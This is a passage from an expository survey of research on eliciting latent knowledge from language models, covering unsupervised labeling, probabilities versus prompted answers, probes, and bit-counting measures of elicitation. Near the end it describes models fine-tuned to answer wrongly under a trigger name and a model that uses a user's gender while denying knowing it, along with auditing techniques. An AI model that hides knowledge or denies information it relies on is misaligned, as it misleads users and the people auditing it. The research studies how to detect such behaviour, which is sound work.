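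Wen and colleagues also trained reward models for Anthropic's Claude. In the paper's first version, they reported that a reward model trained without human labels scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's production labels. An assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with the first reward model won 60% of comparisons against its human-supervised counterpart. The revised version used the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 comparisons each, the reward model trained on human labels was better on average. The two resulting assistants were about equal overall, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

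### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, asked which parts of ICM produced these results. They first gave the model worked examples with random labels. This alone closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many with gold labels. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought the model within a point of its score with gold examples.

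The examples must have helped by conveying the task and the format, as in Min and colleagues' experiments with random labels, so the base models' low accuracy in the table was partly due to how the question was asked. The prompts in Wen and colleagues' code also ended in a stray space, after which Llama tends to predict numbers instead of words. Removing the space improved accuracy a little without examples and more with them.

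On GSM8K, random examples stalled at about 61%, while gold examples reached 68%. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as the worked examples for the next, removed most of the difference. Together with the rules against contradictions, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap on the three datasets without searching for mutual predictability. Bootstrapping may still increase mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label depends on earlier ones.

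The rule for TruthfulQA leaks information about the correct answers because it requires two answers to the same question to get the same label if their gold labels match, and different labels if they don't. For a question with seven answers, this leaves only two of the 128 possible labelings, so the rule supplies six of the seven bits. If the model is sure about one answer, it can infer the other six labels. But Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately without the rule, so the leak probably doesn't explain most of the result.

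Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 examples. Without gold labels, nobody would know when to stop. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of examples, because each step requires a prediction for every label assigned so far.

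Whether the unsupervised methods matched gold labels also depended on the size of the training set. When it grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained about 10 percentage points, while the researchers' unsupervised methods gained less, stayed flat or collapsed. The researchers take this to mean that the larger training runs teach the model something new. On that reading, gold labels and ICM performed alike on small sets because both were mainly bringing out what the model already had.

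### Coherent labels that are wrong

Coherence affects what a model learns from labels. Wen and colleagues randomly changed ICM's labels while keeping their accuracy the same, and the altered labels always worked much worse as examples. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If that understanding is wrong, coherent labels will reinforce the error.

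*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* shows that ICM, the search that seemed to find truth in TruthfulQA, can also find what a group of people believes. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) put a description of a group, such as the people of one country, before survey questions and used ICM to infer the group's answers. With Llama 3.1 70B, the inferred answers worked as well as the real ones when used as examples for predicting further opinions (71.7% against 71.2% on a survey of many countries). The inferred answers also did about eight points better than answers that were equally accurate but less coherent.

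The method didn't help with every group. Predictions for Nigeria and Russia didn't improve significantly, and those for Brazil got worse. With a smaller model, OLMo-3-7B, the inferred answers did more harm than good on three of four datasets.

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible. They paired poems so that only one of each pair mentioned the sun, defined that one as better, and prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. The task works as a control because the model had no information about the preference. It also shows that coherence doesn't identify the labeling an experimenter wants. Labels based on the word "sun" would be easy to predict from one another once a model had picked up the rule, but nothing directed the search toward them.

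A shared misconception is a more serious problem. Suppose popular belief and the truth agree on 900 of 1,000 claims. Labels based on popular belief will be about as coherent as labels based on the truth, and ICM will return whichever set the model predicts more confidently. If experimenters can check only claims among the 900, they will find no errors in either set of labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for trusting coherence, but its argument has the same weakness. The paper defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviors, so the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description under the pretrained model. It argues that choosing these labels guards against overfitting because the pretrained model is the best available approximation to the source of the data. But a common mistake can also have a short description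 under a model trained on human writing.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested situations like this. They tried several methods that read a model's internal states, as well as bootstrapping, which they used in place of ICM because it had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute. In one test, they took pairs of GSM8K solutions and added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution in each pair. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution had a much smaller effect, presumably because punctuation is less salient to the model.

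Another test used political statements labeled independently for factual correctness and political leaning. All the methods sorted the statements mainly by leaning when the prompt asked about leaning, and all but one type of ensemble still did when it asked about factual correctness. But on news comments that varied in both toxicity and sexual explicitness, only bootstrapping sorted by whichever trait the prompt asked about, while the other methods defaulted to toxicity.

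Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with statements of political values, which have no correct label. A good method would assign high confidence to its labels for the math and low confidence to its labels for the political statements. Some methods ranked correct math solutions above incorrect ones quite reliably, but none assigned much higher confidence to the math labels than to the political ones.

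## Probabilities, answers and internal states compared

An experimenter can test what a language model knows by grading its written answers, comparing the probabilities it gives to different texts, or examining its internal states, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers can apply several of these methods to the same model and the same questions to check whether one reveals knowledge that another misses.

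### Asking a model about grammar

Grammar is well suited to comparing a model's probabilities with its answers because the probabilities need little interpretation. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The experimenter can read these two probabilities directly, or quote the words in a question and ask the model what comes next. A model that answered such questions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

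In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tried both methods with three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They used four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judging single sentences, and picking the better of two sentences. They worded the question for each task in three ways.

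Measuring probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model questions. The two methods agreed less as tasks moved further from next-word prediction. Showing both sentences side by side made the answers more accurate for every model that did better than chance, so part of the difficulty was judging a sentence on its own. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar is not good evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule. However, their prompts contained no worked examples, and Shrivastava and colleagues later found that even examples with random labels can help a base model a great deal.

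Some models barely respond to the content of such questions. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) gave 19 models 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, one standard and one not. They labeled the sentences A and B, asked which was standard, and then asked again with the order swapped. Ten models chose the same sentence both times for fewer than 5% of the pairs, so they almost always chose the same letter. Post-training mattered more here than size. A model with 12 billion parameters was among the ten, while a post-trained model with 4 billion chose the same sentence both times for about two thirds of the pairs.

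One model had the third-highest accuracy when asked, although it chose the same sentence in both orders for fewer than one pair in five. Babarytskyi and colleagues treat this consistency rate as a measure of the preference for one position. But they calculated accuracy by averaging the log-odds over both orders, which cancels any constant preference for one letter. The accuracy may well reflect knowledge of grammar that is too weak to change which letter is more probable.

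### Larger models do better when asked

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) extended the comparison to 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using about a thousand pairs of English sentences and eight ways of asking. Comparing string probabilities gave better results for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, while asking gave better results for models with 70 billion or more.

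The result limits what one can conclude from the earlier experiments. Small models may fail because they can't handle the question, and comparing the probabilities of two strings avoids that problem. But once a model handles questions well, this comparison can miss knowledge that the model's answers show.

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside grammar when they scored models on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. For models with 2 billion parameters, the most informative method was to hide the answer options and measure the probability of the correct answer's text. Listing the options and grading the chosen letter became increasingly competitive for models with 7 billion parameters or more. These choices can affect which model looks best. In one comparison of six small Norwegian models,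 two defensible sets of scoring rules produced nearly opposite rankings, and the model ranked first under one set came last under the other.

Both of Song and colleagues' readouts were accurate, but they often disagreed about which sentence was better. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance, was only about 0.25. This raises the question of whether a model's answers draw on its own string probabilities at all. Song and colleagues tested this in three steps:

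1. For each pair of sentences, they measured how strongly a model's string probabilities favored one of them.
2. They measured how strongly the same model's answers favored one of them when asked.
3. They checked whether the answers predicted the model's own string probabilities better than those of a near twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start.

Two good models will agree on most sentences because both have learned English, so a match between a model's answers and its probabilities isn't enough to show that it can report them. The comparison with a twin controls for this. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match its twin's.

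Song and colleagues found that a model's answers predicted a twin's string probabilities about as well as its own. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. They got the same result when they repeated the test with next-word prediction, including on nonsense sentences with no correct continuation. Other researchers have reported that models can predict their own behavior after being fine-tuned to do so, and these experiments don't rule that out. They do show that asking a model without that fine-tuning about a text is no substitute for measuring the text's code length.

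### Reading a rating from probabilities

Probabilities can also replace a written answer on a rating scale. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* asks a model to rate something from 1 to 9, ends the prompt just before the number, and records the code length of each digit. The digit with the shortest code is the rating. The spread of probability over the other digits measures uncertainty.

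In one task, models rated how ecological or technological a word is in its context. For "bug" in a sentence about a garden insect, versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters gave high ecological ratings and low technological ones, and the ratings reversed for a software bug. The version with 3 billion parameters rated both meanings 1 on every scale. According to the paper, small models were sometimes confident in wrong ratings, so a narrow spread doesn't guarantee a correct rating.

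Another task used 30 pairs of passages that share key phrases but use them figuratively in one passage and literally in the other. On a five-point scale, the 14-billion-parameter base model rated the figurative passage higher 95% of the time, compared with 67% for its post-trained version. On a nine-point scale, the figures were 70% and 68%. The gap on the five-point scale may therefore be due to the scale rather than to post-training hiding knowledge present in the base model.

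This readout still depends on the model understanding a question, so it is closer to Hu and Levy's questions than to their string probabilities. The paper also didn't compare its ratings with written ratings from the same models, so we can't tell whether the probabilities contain anything the written answers lack, beyond a measure of uncertainty.

### When one answer has many wordings

In most grammar tests, the two sentences differ by a word or so, which makes their probabilities easy to compare. Answers to other questions can differ in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man who wants to submerge himself in water, choosing between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a language model will put high probability on "bathtub" or "a bathtub". Probabilities sum to one, so any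 probability on these strings leaves less for "whirlpool bath". A model could therefore put most of its probability on correct answers and still give the listed one less than it gives "cup".

Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a few neutral words, such as "the answer is:". In bits, this is

corrected score = log2 [ P(option | question) / P(option | neutral words) ]

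which is the prompt score of the question, with the option as the target. With invented numbers, "whirlpool bath" might have a probability of 1/1,024 after the question and 1/131,072 after the neutral words, for a score of 7 bits. "Cup" might have 1/256 and 1/512, for a score of 1 bit. The raw probabilities favor the cup and the corrected score favors the bath.

The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model under three rules for choosing an answer from the same model's probabilities.

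| Benchmark | Highest probability | Highest average log-probability per token | Highest corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction raises accuracy on OpenBookQA by almost 25 percentage points without any training or search for a better prompt. The probabilities already contained information that the usual way of choosing an answer does not use.

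The correction loses on some benchmarks, including HellaSwag and ARC Easy. A language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and many of them sound strange even without the passage. Given only the neutral words, GPT-3 can get 43.5% right, while guessing would get 25%. How natural an ending sounds is therefore useful evidence on this test, and the correction removes it. In ARC Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, which the correction also penalizes. Someone who picks the best rule for each benchmark after seeing the results is using the answer key. In practice, *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies Holtzman and colleagues' correction to three benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, and divides by length in characters on others, including ARC Easy and HellaSwag.

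Holtzman and colleagues also tested whether competition between wordings explains the gain. In COPA, a model might have to complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". They reversed the sentences, so the model scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Both options then have the same target text, so wordings can't compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but made almost no difference in the reversed one.

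They conclude that competition between wordings is the main cause of the low raw scores, but their accuracy figures only partly support this. Turning the sentences around raised the accuracy of raw probabilities from 69% to 73% for a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion parameters, but lowered it from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest GPT-3. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may account for some of this. Another way to prevent competition is to list the options in the prompt. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that this can put nearly all of a model's probability on the listed answers after a single worked example, but doesn't always make the model more accurate.

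### Likely text and true text

Even after differences in wording are accounted for, a language model predicts what people write, and people often write things that are wrong. For example, standard Ukrainian has a special form for addressing someone, so a man called Oleh becomes "Olezhe", but many speakers use the plain name. In the Ukrainian experiment, the 19 models on average gave the standard form the higher probability in only 15% of pairs, compared with 95% for subject-verb agreement.

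Babarytskyi and colleagues considered whether length caused the low scores, since the standard form is about half a token longer. Dividing by the number of tokens raised the figure to 32%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing. A base model with further training on Ukrainian reached 95% on this measure, so the test can detect the knowledge where it exists. The other models' low scores could mean that they have not learned the rule, or that they have learned it but still predict the form people use more. Asking about the standard form should distinguish these two cases. Average accuracy when asked was 33%, but many of those models were choosing answers by position.

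The comparison of "true" and "false" framings from *Cognitive Training for Language Models* is meant to deal with this problem. For a statement s, one can write it in bits as

truth score = log2 [ P(s | "The following statement is true") / P(s | "The following statement is false") ]

The truth score is the difference between the prompt scores of the two framings. Suppose a statement takes 40 bits after "true" and 43 after "false", which gives a truth score of 3 bits in favor of "true". A clumsy wording of the same statement might take 60 and 63 bits and get the same truth score, because whatever makes a text likely or unlikely in general cancels out.

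If the model's probabilities were fully consistent, then by Bayes' rule the score would also equal the log-odds the model gives to "true" after reading the statement, minus the log-odds it gave to "true" before reading anything. This holds only approximately for real models.

The framings remove the effect of a statement's wording but not of its popularity. The model learned from people who used the labels "true" and "false", so a mistake that most writers call true will tend to score as true. Absurd falsehoods pose the opposite risk, because writers who announce a false statement usually give one that somebody might believe, such as a popular myth. An absurd falsehood might therefore be very unlikely after either framing, and its truth score would then depend on tiny probabilities that are mostly noise. In a long statement, the framing may also lose its influence after the first few words,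 in line with Yu and colleagues' result on short prompts and long answers.

One can also put the statement first and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. The scored words are then the same for every statement, but one of them may be more likely regardless of the statement. In preliminary tests for *Extending Minimal Pairs*, "No" was consistently more probable than "Yes", even where "Yes" seemed right. Making the same comparison on statements with known answers would show how large such a bias is.

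### Measuring facts without depending on one question

The LAMA experiments showed that the wording of a question can also determine whether a model gets a fact right. *Under the Influence* (2026) counts a fact as learned only if the right answer is the most likely candidate under each of three different templates. This makes a lucky wording much less likely to decide the result, but one awkward template can make a known fact look unknown. The rule also still favors short answers because it uses total log-probabilities.

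In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed testing what a model knows without asking it a question. They give the model a list of examples of the same relation, such as physicists and their years of birth, followed by a new name. They then compare the probability of the right answer with the probabilities of alternatives. They report that this method reveals more facts than written questions do. The examples also show what kind of answer is needed, but the comparison largely removes that advantage if the alternatives are equally familiar.

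Pezeshkpour (2023), in *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, takes a different approach and gives the model the answer. The program records the probabilities of all possible next words after "Barack Obama is married to". It then puts the sentence "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama" in front and records them again. If the model already knew the fact, the probabilities should hardly change. Pezeshkpour measures the change in two ways, where P is the distribution before the model gets the answer and Q the distribution after:

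change in entropy = H(P) − H(Q)

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over words k of P(k) × log2 [ P(k) / Q(k) ]

The entropy measure can be badly wrong when a model is confident in a mistake. Suppose the model first gives "Hillary" a probability of 0.95 and "Michelle" 0.01, and these swap after it sees the sentence. The entropy is the same before and after, so the measure would count the fact as known. The divergence is about 6.2 bits, which shows that the model was wrong.

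A prompt score has to be read differently when the prompt contains the answer, because a high score then means that the model did not know the fact. In the same example, the sentence about Michelle Obama scores log2(0.95/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, with this model. With a model that already gave "Michelle" a probability of 0.9, it would score less than a tenth of a bit.

To test the measures, Pezeshkpour needed facts that a model knows to different degrees. He took facts that BERT and T5, another Google model, did poorly on, and fine-tuned the models on sentences ranging from complete ones, such as "John is married to Niki", to just the two names, such as "William Sophia". He then checked how often each measure rated the fact with the fuller sentence as better known. The divergence did so in 74.5% of cases for BERT and 67.8% for T5, compared with 51.6% and 30.9% for a measure based on the rank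 of the right answer. The test assumes that a fuller sentence teaches the model more, which is plausible but hard to confirm independently.

When Pezeshkpour applied the divergence to summaries written by InstructGPT, an early post-trained version of GPT-3, it separated correct facts from invented ones only for some relations. For birthplaces, the divergence averaged 1.3 for correct facts and 2.5 for incorrect ones, as one would expect if models invent what they don't know. For capitals, the two averages were almost equal, and for citizenship, the average was higher for correct facts. He also found that putting a fact in the prompt was a poor substitute for fine-tuning on it when the fact concerned a location or a language.

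### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a definition of knowledge that works for probabilities and internal states alike. It starts from a scoring function S(q, a), which can be anything that uses the model to rate an answer a to a question q. For each question, one lists the correct answers in all their wordings and the plausible wrong ones, and forms every pair of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

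K = share of pairs in which S(q, correct answer) > S(q, wrong answer)

averaged over different phrasings of the question. K = 1 means perfect knowledge: every correct wording ranks above every wrong answer. The scoring function is part of the definition, so the same model can have a high K under one function and a low K under another. Gekhman and colleagues call a function external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use the computations in between. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

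In the experiment they compared three external functions:

- the probability of the answer after the question
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct.

The internal function was a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's internal state after the model reads the question and answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 separate questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly.

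They tested post-trained versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. These relations have a single, hard-to-guess answer. For each question, they sampled 1,000 replies and used another language model to mark them as right or wrong. The correct answer never came up for 64% of the questions, so they added it to the replies for those. They used only one phrasing per question because they had limited computing power.

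The probe beat the best external function for every model and every relation. Its K was on average 40% higher in relative terms, 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Among the external functions, the probability of "True" always did best, so even by external measures alone, the models were better at recognizing a right answer than at producing it.

One of their examples is the question of who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset, close to zero. The two correct and four wrong candidates form eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The answer's probability was higher for the correct answer in three of these pairs. The probability of "True" was higher for it in five, and the probe's score in all eight.

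### Answers that never appeared in a thousand attempts

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 replies were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when the correct answer also had to have a probability below 0.01.

An answer with a code length of 20 bits would turn up about once in a million replies, so its absence from 1,000 is unsurprising. It is more surprising that the model's internal states can single it out. Raw probabilities can't do so in these cases, because an answer too unlikely to appear in 1,000 attempts almost always has a lower probability than some wrong answer that did appear. Cooper and colleagues did use code lengths to identify passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that a model would almost never write, but they had comparable unseen text as a baseline. Gekhman and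 colleagues compared each answer only with competing answers and did not correct for how unlikely its wording was to begin with.

A correction like Holtzman and colleagues' might therefore recover part of the hidden knowledge from probabilities alone. "Volvo Buses" is an unusual string, and the question may have made it much more likely even though it remained improbable. Gekhman and colleagues did not include such a score among their three external functions. Their 40% is the gap between one probe and those three functions. The definition requires a comparison with every possible external function, which nobody can make.

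The probe is also open to Shin and colleagues' objection that a classifier can learn the task itself. Gekhman and colleagues took care to keep facts from the test questions out of its training data. The probe probably didn't learn to recognize the style of the dataset's answers, because its correct examples were replies the model had written. A rule about which kinds of answers tend to be right would help little in ranking several manufacturers for the same bus. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the model.

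Using the probe to choose among the sampled replies helped only a little. Accuracy averaged 21.2% when the model wrote its most likely next token at each step, 22.3% when the researchers chose the reply with the highest total probability, and 23.7% when they chose with the probe. It rose to 32.0% when they added the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing. That requires an answer key, but the gain shows how much accuracy the models lost because they never produced a correct answer that the probe would have picked.

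### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose hidden knowledge was known in advance, unlike that of the models in Gekhman and colleagues' study. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, so that the model gave correct answers when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and made a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, with "Bob" in the prompt, the model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. The same model can give the right answer for Alice, so a wrong answer for Bob doesn't mean that the information is missing.

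Mallen and colleagues then tried to read the truth from the model's internal states in Bob's prompts, using probes trained only on Alice's prompts, where the model's answers are correct. The best method used contrast pairs, adding each of the two possible answers to the question and combining the resulting internal states. They measured how often a probe rated a true item above a false one, then rescaled the result so that a probe that follows Bob scores 0% and one trained on Alice's correct answers scores 100%. The best probe scored 89%, or 75% when it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones.

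Probes worked best in the middle of the network. Closer to the output, it became harder to predict whether a probe trained on Alice's prompts would follow the truth in Bob's. Information about the truth was still present in the last layer, where a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts could separate true from false almost as well as one trained on Alice's. A model computes the probabilities of all its tokens from that layer's state, so much of this information should also affect the probabilities of tokens other than "True" and "False", even when those two follow Bob's mistakes. This information would be implicit knowledge in Hongler and Emil's terms.

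Methods that searched for a pattern of truth without labels did much worse when applied directly to all the prompts. One of them, Contrast Consistent Search, looks for a direction in the internal states along which a statement and its negation are classified oppositely. It recovered 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, and a related method recovered 36%. Like mutual predictability, these methods can't determine which of two opposite labelings is the true one, so Mallen and colleagues had to use some correct labels to choose between them. They also tried random directions and found that some separated true from false reasonably well once the researchers had chosen the sign. A proposed truth direction therefore needs to perform better than random directions tested in the same way.

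All seven of their methods read internal states rather than scoring prompts. The models would suit a prompt-scoring test well, since replacing "Bob" with "Alice" should save many bits on the correct answers and takes only a few bits to specify. But only someone who knows what the names do would think of trying it.

Cywiński and colleagues studied a harder case in 2025, in which a model uses a piece of information but denies having it. One of their models wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An auditor model then tried to guess the secret using different techniques. One of the most effective was to write the first few words of the tested model's reply and let it continue. Methods that read internal states also helped.

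The study judged these techniques by whether the auditor guessed the secret, not by how many bits they saved on it, so it doesn't show how well prompt scores would do. An experimenter could easily extend the study by measuring how much the same opening words raise the probability of the secret in the trained model and in the version from before the secret was added. The earlier version would be a strict control, because any bits the words saved there could not have come from the secret.

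## How many bits it takes to bring out an ability

In Mallen and colleagues' models, replacing "Bob" with "Alice" takes too few bits to contain the ability to answer correctly, so the model must have had that ability already. The same reasoning applies to solving math problems or translating French, as long as adding the ability to a model that lacked it would take many bits. Bringing out an ability a model already has is called elicitation, and supplying a new one is called teaching. Several research groups have tried to tell the two apart by counting the bits that someone has to add.

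### Task complexity

The superficial alignment hypothesis (Zhou et al., 2023) holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and that later training mostly teaches it the format for talking to users. Supporters pointed to models fine-tuned on only a thousand examples, adapters with few parameters, and prompts that work without training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) compares all three by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length.

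They define a task T by its inputs, the frequency of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. If δ is the score to be reached and θ stands for a model's parameters, then

C(T_δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program when it can use θ for free

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The first quantity is the task's complexity, and the last is the information the model holds about the task. As with the net score, added bits count as a penalty, but here they are used to reach a level of task accuracy instead of a shorter code length. A program can always ignore the model, so the information is never negative. Apart from a small constant, the information can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the model, because a program without free access to the model could include that description.

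### Prompts, data and adapters as programs

To measure lengths in practice, Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote Python scripts that adapt a model to a task. They counted the script and everything stored with it, but not the standard software libraries. The stored material took one of three forms:

- A prompt, usually with a few worked examples. The script decompresses it with the model and puts it in front of every question.
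- Training examples, also compressed with the model. The script decompresses a batch, trains the model on it and moves on to the next.
- An adapter, which costs 16 bits for each trained parameter. In one variant, training also determines how many parameters to keep and how precisely to store them.

The bit count includes the length of the program but not the search for it. For an adapter trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, only the adapter's own length counts, because the final program no longer needs the examples. The information gained from the search is still limited, because it has to fit into the program.

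The three tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as writing without commas. The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Their developers have published the training data, so anyone can look up what each model was trained on and when.

With no added prompt, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised the larger Olmo3 to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs were prompts, and for those the script alone takes 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, its compressed prompt took about 650 bits, or 80 bytes. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a reference translation.

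Much of the jump on GSM8K may come from learning the answer format. The conclusion still holds, because 80 bytes can't teach arithmetic, and a model that failed only because it didn't know the format could already solve the problems.

Higher scores required longer programs. A program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, brought the larger Olmo3 to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. Training on a selection of examples worked best at medium lengths, and the longest programs used adapters. On IFEval, all the models reached their highest scores with little more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes). By comparison, the text used to pretrain these models takes up tens of terabytes.

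### Base models, untrained models and post-trained models

The same methods applied to networks with random parameters serve as a control, like Zhong and colleagues' untrained BERT. With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 design, no program got the random network above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the best program for the base model reached 67.6%. The fine-tuning data alone could not have produced that ability, at least with these methods. The control is less informative on IFEval, where the random network reached 26.6% and the base model 68.5%, because almost any text satisfies some of the rules, such as the one against commas.

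Post-training changed how long the programs had to be more than it changed their best scores. The base version of the smaller Olmo3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its highest score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. The post-trained version hardly improved with programs longer than about 10,000 bits. SmolLM3's highest scores also rose with post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

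Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training reduces the number of bits needed to reach it. Their result doesn't show that post-training only brought out abilities the model already had, because post-training may also have added information that a base model has to get from the program. Olmo3's post-training data amounts to about 180 gigabytes, and the researchers point out that the post-training data for both model families included training material for GSM8K and IFEval.

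### Why every length is an upper bound

A task may have a shorter working program than the one found, and no algorithm can find the shortest program for every task. The measured lengths are therefore upper bounds on how much information each task requires.

SmolLM3 shows how large the overstatement can be. The base model reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits. That is the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter, so the program probably contained a complete fine-tuned copy. A program could in principle contain the GSM8K training data instead, which takes only about 30 million bits, and repeat the fine-tuning. The true requirement would then be more than a thousand times smaller.

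The same point applies to earlier work that compressed the changes made by fine-tuning to one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, that is still 3 billion bits, a hundred times the length of the training data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried to shorten their programs by combining training examples with a few trained parameters that weight each example's effect. This didn't help, which could mean that their bounds are nearly tight or that the method was poor.

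C(T_δ), the length without a model, is even harder to find. Nobody knows the shortest program that solves school mathematics without a language model, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues never computed I(T_δ; θ). Subtracting one upper bound from another wouldn't help, because the result could be too high or too low.

### Very small changes to a model

Other researchers have looked for the smallest change to a model's parameters that brings out an ability. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Across several kinds of tasks and models, the share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve as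 more parameters were trained, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, or 208 bits, which raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. The numbers scale fixed random changes to the model's layers, and anyone can regenerate these changes. Supervised training of 13 numbers on written solutions reached only 83%.

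The researchers suspect that supervised training has to store every detail of the solutions, relevant or not, while a reward conveys only whether an answer was right. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes, the rewards come to at most 90,000 bits. This explanation fits a result from Tan and colleagues, in which an adapter stored planted secrets under supervised training but not under reinforcement learning.

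The rise from 76% may overstate the ability that 208 bits brought out. Another table in the paper, which uses baselines from other researchers, lists the untrained model at 88.2%. Training 13 numbers on harder problems added only 3.6 points to that score. Harder tests give better evidence, and across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. If so, the bits brought out knowledge of those problems as well as a general ability to reason.

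Trained parameters can be compressed into far fewer bits than they normally take up. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), adapters with nearly 4,000 trained parameters took 7,726 bits for mathematics and 3,426 for code after each parameter was rounded to one of five values. At 16 bits per parameter, each adapter would have taken about 64,000 bits.

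In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) measured the size of the smallest compressed adapter that keeps 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning, using three datasets and seven models. The sizes differed greatly between models, and a dataset that needed more bits than another on one model could need fewer on a different model. A bit count measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the count on another.

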